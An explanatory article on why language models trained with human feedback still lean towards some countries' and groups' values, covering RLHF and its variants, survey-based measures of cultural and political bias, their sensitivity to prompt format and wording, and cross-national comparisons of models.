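# Why value bias remains in language models trained with human feedback

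## What is value bias, and what does training on human feedback change?

Value bias is a systematic lean in a language model's answers towards some people's values, judged against a stated reference point. Language models first learn by predicting vast amounts of text. Developers then train them on examples and judgements from people, so that they answer helpfully and avoid giving offence. This further training makes the models much more polite and useful, but it has not brought their answers equally close to everyone's values. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put survey questions to a model that Anthropic had trained in this way. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Residual value bias is the lean that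 researchers still find after such training.

Suppose a user with elderly parents at home is offered a good job abroad and asks a language model whether to take it. The model might sympathise with the parents, then encourage the user to go and arrange help from a distance. It might congratulate the user but suggest staying, because the parents need help now and other jobs will come. Or it might tell the user that only a selfish child would leave. Nearly everybody would want the insult gone, whatever they thought the user should do. The other two answers are both polite, and sensible people give each of them. A model that never insults anyone may still have a value bias if it recommends the job in nine conversations out of ten.

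Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a fuller version of this dilemma. The user is an eldest child whose younger siblings cannot manage alone and whose extended family calls staying a duty. Across ten dilemmas and ten countries, the models' advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than local survey answers would predict. The audit is small, and other AI models did the scoring. Still, its measure does not depend on rudeness, and the models refused none of the prompts.

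Advice can also be culturally misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with the norms or values of the people who receive it, even if it contains no rude words. For example, a casual suggestion to move one's parents into a care home might seem ordinary in one country and hurtful in another. Developers can train models to avoid such answers too. This narrows the range of answers a model gives but doesn't determine which of the remaining answers it gives most often.

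### Values, stances and reference points

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. This definition covers visible behaviour and does not depend on whether the model has convictions. Advice to take the job might express personal growth, and advice to stay might express filial piety. Both are among the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues catalogued from about 308,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, but filial piety is one of many values that each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. That rarity alone is not enough to show a bias, since few of the conversations may have concerned anyone's parents.

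A stance is narrower. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use the word for the explicit position that a response takes on a particular question, which they sort into support, neutral or oppose. They then measure a model's value on a topic by averaging its stances over many questions and many sampled answers:

$$V(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i,\;b_i,\;c_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers sampled from the model on topic $T$, and $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are the probabilities that answer $i$ supports the topic, is neutral or opposes it. For example, if 10% of the answers about staying near ageing parents support it, 20% are neutral and 70% oppose it, the model's value on that topic is the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The probabilities are averaged because a single answer could be an accident of wording or sampling.

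Those three numbers describe a lean, but nobody can call it a bias without saying what the numbers ought to have been. One common reference point is the opinions of a population. When the World Values Survey (2023) asked people in China in 2018 whether children have a duty to care for an ill parent, 62% agreed strongly and another 36.2% agreed. In Chile in the same year the World Values Survey recorded 23.7% and 41.1%. A Twitter user's map in the Institute for Family Studies' *Commitment to Family in Increasingly Post-Christian Europe* puts agreement with a duty of long-term care at 93% in Georgia and 16% in the Netherlands. The imaginary model above looks badly skewed beside Chinese or Georgian opinion and perhaps not skewed at all beside Dutch opinion. (Accepting a duty of care is not quite the same as thinking that one should turn down a job, so even this comparison is loose.)

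How far a model's advice appears to be from local values depends on the survey question as well as the country. Jeripity Venkata compared the advice on the eldest child's dilemma with responses to a question about obedience. China scores 3.08 on that question, almost exactly in the middle of a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). More than 98% of Chinese respondents accept a duty to care for an ill parent, so the same advice to leave would probably have looked much further from local values if that question had been the benchmark.

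A second reference point is even-handedness, which requires an answer to give each side a fair hearing and favour neither. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) describes such output from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When given the opening of a sentence about abortion access in America, the model called the topic complex and sensitive and set out arguments for and against.

Developers' stated norms can also serve as the standard. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, argue that anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose some principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden or implicit. They wrote down about ten and acknowledge that they chose them in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes. By this standard, an answer is unbiased if it fits the published principles, even if people around the user disagree with it.

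The same answer can meet one standard and fail another. A reply that gives equal space to the job and the parents is even-handed but far from the Chinese survey figures. Which standard a model should meet is a moral and political question that measurement can't settle.

### From base model to RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a second model, fitted to human judgements, scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each stage of this process for InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3.

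Training on human feedback starts with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and has no settled role as an adviser. If a user asks it about the job abroad, it might answer, or it might continue writing the user's letter. When Tam gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the words "The ACLU fights for", the model continued in the first person plural, as if it were the American Civil Liberties Union. A base model's answers express values, but those values change with the speaker the prompt suggests.

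The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, to write demonstrations of good answers. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, and the dataset as a whole was more than 96% English. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each demonstration. This stage includes no rejected answers for comparison, so if the demonstrations of career advice tend to encourage the user, the model learns to do the same.

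The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their rankings show which answers they preferred, but not why.

From these comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to choices:

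$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point advantage for $y_1$ gives about 73%. Each reward is a single number that combines the effects of accuracy, tone, length and any sympathy with the advice itself, without separating them.

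In the last stage the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to score higher. This stage needs no fresh human labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard RLHF objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

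The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, theprompts come from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model as it was at the end of SFT. Training maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$ that the developer sets.

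Suppose that after SFT the model splits evenly between advising the user to go and advising the user to stay, and that reinforcement learning moves the split to 90:10. The divergence is then about 0.37. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04 points of reward, so the shift increases the training objective if it raises the average reward by more than that. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the SFT model.

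Developers include the penalty because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from, and a language model that produces very different answers can get high scores for poor text. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model can end up producing only a few high-reward answers. The penalty also makes the best solution to the objective a reweighted version of the reference model, so the reference model influences the final answers.

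Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. When the prompt asked for respectful output, the InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of social stereotyping, but these tests are only indirect evidence about value bias. Their own account of the result is more relevant. They say the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values. They also say that more work is needed on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do, and the question about the job abroad is such a prompt.

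### Relatives of RLHF

Developers have since created variants of this recipe. Post-training covers everything developers do after building the base model, and preference training covers RLHF and related methods that train models on comparisons between answers.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, using the reference model as a baseline.

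Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harmfulness with a model's own judgements, which follow a short list of written principles. The model first learns from answers it has revised to follow these principles. Reinforcement learning then trains it further, using a preference model that combines AI judgements of harmlessness with human judgements of helpfulness.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average replaces PPO's "value model", an extra network that estimates expected reward, not moral values.

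Writers often call any model trained on human feedback "RLHF-trained", but many of these models were trained differently. One example is Llama 3.1, which appears often in research on value bias. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It used a reward model only to select and filter training data, chiefly through rejection sampling, in which the current model wrote about 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and the highest-scoring one became an example to imitate. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. Tam points out that no stage of Llama 3.1's post-training used reinforcement learning.

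| Model | Training after the base model | Where the feedback came from | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | SFT, reward model, PPO | Rankings by about 40 contractors | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's Constitutional AI models | SFT on revised answers, preference model, reinforcement learning | People for helpfulness, an AI model for harmlessness | Bai and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO | Comparisons by human annotators | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
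| DeepSeekMath-RL | SFT, GRPO | A reward model trained on whether answers were correct | *DeepSeekMath* |

The source of the feedback can vary independently of the algorithm, and it may affect value bias at least as much. DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics and gave no direct signal about jobs or parents. Meta's annotators compared ordinary conversations, but Meta discarded the pairs in which they found one answer only slightly or marginally better. Two equally courteous replies about the job abroad would therefore have entered the preference data only if an annotator clearly favoured one.

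Current training recipes combine these methods. *WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual components, with GRPO a common choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 among the models trained with GRPO. Some of the evidence on residual value bias therefore comes from RLHF in the strict sense and some from related methods, and results for one method do not necessarily hold for another. In a controlled comparison, Bhatia and colleagues found that different preference-training algorithms produced models with different values even from the same preference data.

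## How is value bias measured, and how far can the results be trusted?

Most studies of value bias take their questions from opinion polls, because thousands of people have already answered them. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that many later studies follow. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

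The researchers put a question and its lettered options into the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every word or symbol that could come next, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" without having the model write anything. They ignore all other continuations, set any "refused" option aside and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. They then compare this distribution with the share of people who chose each option. Representativeness is the average match across all questions. To test steerability, the researchers repeat the process after telling the model to answer as, for example, a Democrat would.

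The comparison has to respect the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that answers "not at all" is badly wrong, but many standard measures would treat the two alike. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other:

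$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W_1\big(D_m(q),D_h(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $D_m(q)$ and $D_h(q)$ are the model's and the people's distributions on question $q$. $Q$ is the set of questions, and $N$ is the number of options. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a survey asks how important it is for grown children to live near ageing parents, on a scale from A ("very important") to D ("not at all important"), and 40% of people choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. For a model that always chooses B, 40% of the probability has to move one step to A, 20% one step to C and 10% two steps to D. The average move is 0.8 steps, so the score is 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73. A model that always chooses A, the most popular answer, is a full step away on average and scores 0.67, because A is further from the answers at the other end of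 the scale.

No fixed answer can score above 0.73 here. Everyone who chose a different option adds at least one step to the distance, so a model that always gives the same answer can score 1 only if the public is unanimous. This limit affects real models. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. To match a divided public, a model would have to give each answer as often as people do.

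Durmus and colleagues built a similar dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, for comparing countries. It has 2,203 questions from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, their score is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution $P_m$ and the country's distribution $P_c$:

$$S=1-\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_m\,\|\,M\big]+\tfrac12\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_c\,\|\,M\big]},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_m+P_c)$$

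The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each distribution with their midpoint $M$. They average the result over all the questions. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this score ignores the order of the options, and in the invented example that reverses the ranking of the two models:

| Model's behaviour | OpinionQA score | GlobalOpinionQA score (base-2 logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
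| Always chooses A | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Always chooses B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Always chooses D | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Puts 25% on each option | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The bottom row shows a problem with these scores. A model that spreads its probability evenly, as it might if the question had no effect on its output, scores better than every fixed answer on both measures.

### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

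The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, supplies the human answers for many of these comparisons. Interviewers question people in dozens of countries and record most answers as numbers, often on a scale from 1 to 10. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the survey's seventh round, which had 1,200 respondents in Czechia and 3,036 in China. To adapt the questionnaire for a model, Libovický changed phrases such as "your life" to "human life" and dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which left 143 questions.

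The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, deference to authority and strong ties between parents and children, to secular-rational values, which give these things less weight. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance and a say in public life. Sweden scores high on both secular-rational and self-expression values. Researchers can place a model on the map using its answers to the same questions and see which countries are closest.

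Self-expression needs to be measured separately from secular versus traditional values. In work that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell cite, OpenAI's GPT models leaned consistently towards self-expression but varied a good deal between secular and traditional values. A model's position on self-expression is therefore a poor guide to how it would treat a traditional value such as duty to one's parents.

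### Classifying free answers

Researchers can let a model write freely and then classify the stance of its response, as Bhatia and colleagues do. This is closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice test, because people who ask a chatbot for advice rarely give it a list of lettered options.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. They asked two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on each proposition, then had GPT-4 sort the results into "agree", "disagree" and "neither". Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, and GPT-4 matched their labels at least 99% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but the prompts had told the models to take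 a clear stance, which makes the answers easier to sort.

Identifying the values behind an answer is harder, and a common approach is to have another model judge them. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o scored 1,440 free answers from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on how far the behaviour fitted a value and how far the answer endorsed it. Other judges might have scored them differently. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave five automatic scorers the same free answers. One detected some value in 53% of them, while the other four did in at least 96%. Two of the five picked the same leading value as a comparison scorer only about a third of the time. Free answers are closer to real use than poll questions, but part of the uncertainty then comes from the scorer instead of the model.

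### Does forcing a choice create the bias?

Tam argues that a forced-choice question can produce the political lean it seems to detect. A model that has to agree or disagree that "the government should regulate corporations more" cannot answer that both sides have a point, and its default answer may happen to be the one the test counts as left-wing. When Tam had Llama 3.1 8B complete open-ended sentences instead, its political answers were balanced.

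Other experiments show how much the format matters. The Political Compass Test offers four answers, none of them neutral. Röttger and colleagues gave it to ten models without requiring them to choose one. Four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, 63% argued both sides of the proposition and only 6% refused outright. Another 22% argued only one side, even though the models were free to hedge.

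Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) re-examined this result in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and also found a hierarchy. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

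A bias that appears only when a model has to choose can still matter, because people sometimes use models to make choices. Someone who asks whether to take a job abroad may want a recommendation, and a system that screens job applications has to favor some candidates over others. The choices are also more than noise. Chetvergov and colleagues had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time and later choose between them. In all 17 model configurations with usable data, the models tended to choose the response they had rated higher, though only ten of these results passed every reliability check.

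Chetvergov and colleagues also compared how each model ranked ten basic values in the different formats. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, but 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The second figure relies on one scorer's results, and the scorers disagreed with one another.

Models sometimes still show a lean when they answer freely instead of choosing from fixed options. The studies that *GYROval* (2026) reviews had mixed results. In one, cultural effects grew stronger when models could answer freely, but in a spot check of GPT-4, five of six free answers were balanced. Jeripity Venkata's audit found an individualist lean in free-form advice. Tam's objection therefore limits what can be concluded about ordinary conversation from forced choices, but it does not establish that the format alone causes the lean.

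### Answers that shift with wording, order and length

Forced choices between two options became popular partly because researchers found that answers to other survey questions changed with the language, the response format and the order of questions and options, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026). In one study that used forced choices, models made the same choice 97% of the time when the two options swapped places, which is much more consistent than answers to ordinary survey questions.

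Khan and colleagues gave five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second experiment, the models judged cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions and barely affected a fourth, the acceptance of hierarchy.

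Small changes in wording have similar effects. Röttger and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 the Political Compass propositions with ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion". Each model's position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time.

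GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its essays. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. On economic propositions, about two-thirds of the changes from multiple choice to essay were towards the political right.

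The length of a model's answers may also affect the values measured. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of five small open models from their short decisions in everyday dilemmas. They then inferred them again from the order in which longer answers presented 5, 10 or 20 arguments. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Part of the difference may come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks.

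The method researchers use to get answers from a model can change their conclusion about its bias. Libovický measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and those of people in a given country. By the same measure, the distance is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled many answers, its distance from American opinion was 0.022, within the range found between Western countries. When Libovický took only the most likely continuation, the distance was 0.188, more than twice that between Germany and Iran.

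In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey and found that the models strongly tended to pick particular letters, above all "A". When they averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options to cancel this out, the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly across the options, whatever the question. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more, but were still closer to an even spread than to the American public's answers.

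This result and text-davinci-003's 99% certainty can both be true. A model that always picks "A" is completely certain under each ordering of the answers, but averaging over the orderings makes it look completely undecided.

When a model's answers are spread evenly across the options, they come closest to those of whichever group is most divided, which distorts comparisons between groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models best matched people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, within the categories of income, ideology and religion, these were the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. The same pattern held for the country comparisons in GlobalOpinionQA. The differences between groups in Santurkar and colleagues' results were also small. OpenAI's base model davinci, for example, scored 0.792 against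 moderates and 0.768 against the very liberal.

Some researchers think the instability has been overstated. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, wrote more than 8,000 questions with GPT-4's help and tested models on paraphrases, translations and related questions. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so. On a scale where a complete reversal scores about 0.46, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 for inconsistency between questions on the same American topic, compared with 0.29 for 84 human participants. However, Llama 3's consistency varied widely by topic. It was perfectly consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, and a value bias would matter most on disputed topics like euthanasia.

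Model size explains part of the disagreement, since Röttger and colleagues ran their paraphrase test on a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5. But Khan and colleagues tested models that were among the largest of their time, and the answers still shifted when the options were reordered. Such effects may usually be small. In the tests by Chetvergov and colleagues, an option's position significantly affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data, but it typically moved the choice rate by only a few percentage points. That is enough to change a close ranking but not to erase a large difference.

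### What a national average hides

Comparing a model with "China" or "Chile" treats each country as having one set of values. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and that it is unclear what a model should do when people in a country disagree. Their score at least keeps the spread of answers, which a point on the Inglehart–Welzel map loses. A country split between two extremes can therefore land in the same place on the map as one where everybody is moderate.

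Averages can also make an exaggerated portrayal of a country look accurate. When Durmus and colleagues told their model to answer as a Russian would, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable and 0.5% to the answer that it is acceptable. Among actual Russians, about 31% called it unacceptable and 42.1% acceptable. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which the models placed all countries near the middle of the scale, so a country whose values were near the middle could appear well represented by accident.

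A model can match the full distribution of a country's answers to each question without matching how answers to different questions are correlated. In many societies, for example, people who want a larger role for religion are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared such correlations and found that the Mistral setup closest to American opinion on single questions was much further from the American pattern of correlations than any two of the human populations were from each other.

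Breaking the data down by age, religion or region, as OpinionQA does for Americans, helps more when opinion within a country is divided. Chinese respondents were almost unanimous about caring for an ill parent, so a breakdown would add little to the national figure on that question. Opinion is more divided on most questions that people ask for advice about.

### Which findings survive

Given these objections, a model's exact coordinates on a political or cultural map can't be trusted, and neither can rankings of countries or groups whose scores are close. A claim that a model best represents some group needs to hold when the answer options are reordered, and the model's answers need to match the group's better than an even spread across the options would. The reported hierarchy of human lives does not hold as a general claim about GPT-4o, because it disappeared when the model could choose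 indifference.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that the left lean keeps its direction across different political tests, and Röttger's paraphrases did not change its direction either. However, these tests share the format that Tam criticises, so they support the claim that many models lean left when made to choose but provide much less evidence about ordinary conversation.

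Evidence for a Western or individualist lean comes from methods with different weaknesses. The country ranking from GlobalOpinionQA may partly reflect which countries are most divided. Jeripity Venkata's small audit of written advice does not have that flaw, though it has others. Because both indicate such a lean, its existence is more credible than any estimate of its size.

Comparisons of one model before and after a stage of training are easier to trust, because researchers can keep the questions, scoring and sampling the same. They still have to vary the order of the options, since training may change how often a model picks the letter "A" regardless of content, as well as the opinions it expresses. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they varied the order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the shift that study found in models trained on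 human feedback, towards the views of liberal and wealthy Americans, was partly an artefact of models favouring particular letters.

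## Whose values do trained models express?

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues tested an Anthropic model trained with both RLHF and Constitutional AI. Its answers best matched those of Americans and a few other, mostly Western, populations, but they could differ widely even from those of the closest country. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

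Anthropic had already tried to make this model reflect a wider range of views. Some of the model's written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and others drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But most of its training text was in English, and most of the people who judged its answers were North Americans.

Durmus and colleagues tried two ways of bringing the model's answers closer to those of people in other countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not help. The model's answers to the Russian questions were still closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Asking how someone from a particular country would answer did bring the answers closer to that country's overall, but it could also produce a caricature. For example, the model exaggerated Russian disapproval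 of sex between unmarried adults. With no country named, it gave that disapproval a probability of only 0.8%. In the survey, about 31% of both Americans and Russians disapproved, so the model's answers showed a national difference that the survey had not found.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared OpenAI's models with 107 countries and territories on the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They tested three models at first and later added GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" or a similar figure, such as a "typical person" or "world citizen". All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, although an average human being might be expected to land near the middle of the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.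 Map positions are sensitive to how researchers ask the questions, so the match with Finland in particular means little, but the distance from Jordan is about twenty times as large and much harder to attribute to wording.

All five models leaned towards self-expression values. On the map's other axis, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular than the global average, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the average.

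Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. This improved the match for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. For some countries it made the match much worse:

| Country | GPT-4o's distance with no country named | GPT-4o's distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
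| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country therefore helps most where the default answers fit worst, and it can worsen a match that was already good. The remaining average distance of 1.57 is about the same as the distance between GPT-4o's default position and Uruguay. Tao and colleagues also caution against assuming the same gains in longer writing, because these are answers to survey questions.

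### Does fluency bring cultural fit?

People rarely tell a chatbot their nationality, but many write to it in their own language. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models that handle a language better also express values closer to those of its speakers. They compared three of Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

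The prompts asked the model for other people's opinions rather than its own. For example, they asked it to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down what they said. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imaginary reply as for or against. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the share of replies in favour of each topic with the share of real people in favour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the topics by popularity in the same order as the public. The best results were around 0.4.

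Among the Gemma models, those more skilled in a language also had a better cultural fit, in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, while Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship and the models more skilled in Dutch had a worse fit. Rystrøm and colleagues later added the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, whose results were also inconsistent. They suggest that greater skill may improve the fit only until a model can understand the question and follow the instructions, after which it doesn't bring the model closer to Danish or Dutch values.

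The American lean also varied by language. In English, all six of the original models were closer to American values than to those of English-speaking countries in general. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to American values than to Dutch ones, and in Danish, three were closer to American values than to Danish ones. In Portuguese, none leaned towards the United States over Portugal and Brazil. A test in English therefore can't establish how a model will treat Brazilians who write to it in Portuguese.

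The best predictor of cultural fit was how consistent a model's own answers were. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the human survey answers, the samples correlated with one another at 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the country. The models' repeated answers agreed less than that in every language. Random variation lowers a correlation even if the model has no bias, so a new model may score better than an old one because its answers are more consistent, even if its values are no closer to the public's.

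### American and Chinese models

All the models discussed so far come from American developers, so their lean might reflect where they were built. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* compares five American and five Chinese models. It uses a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, that scores countries on six dimensions, including individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. The researchers told each model to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of the countries' 20 languages.

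To correct for the models' tendency to place every country near the middle of the scales, the researchers calculated a ratio for each country $c$:

$$R_c=\frac{\tfrac16\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left|h_{c,d}-\bar h_d\right|}{E_c}$$

Here $h_{c,d}$ is the country's real score on dimension $d$, $\bar h_d$ is the average score across all countries, and $E_c$ is the average error in the models' portrayal of the country. The United States scored highest at 1.99, and Germany was second at 1.13. China scored 0.87, and Bangladesh was last at 0.59.

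If the error is also an average over the six dimensions, a model that gave every country the international average would score 1. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, including China, so the international average would have been more accurate for China than the models' portrayals. The same error produces a higher score for a country further from the average, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the American lead.

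The American and Chinese models both matched the values of the United States better than those of China, and the Chinese models matched American values even better than the American models did. The models also tended to match a country's values better when its main language made up more of the web.

Several newer comparisons found the opposite, that models resemble people in the country they come from. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B) whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. The American models generally agreed, for instance, that governments should ban unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six of Hofstede's dimensions, the two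 groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do. Changing the language of the prompt did not remove the pattern.

That comparison included only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. This guarantees a gap between them and probably exaggerates its size, but it doesn't determine the direction. If the six dimensions were independent, the chance of all six matching by luck would be 1 in 64. They aren't fully independent, since one statement can count towards several dimensions. Models from the same four families also assigned the statements to dimensions. Human checkers confirmed about 95% of those assignments in a sample, although the checkers had American and European backgrounds.

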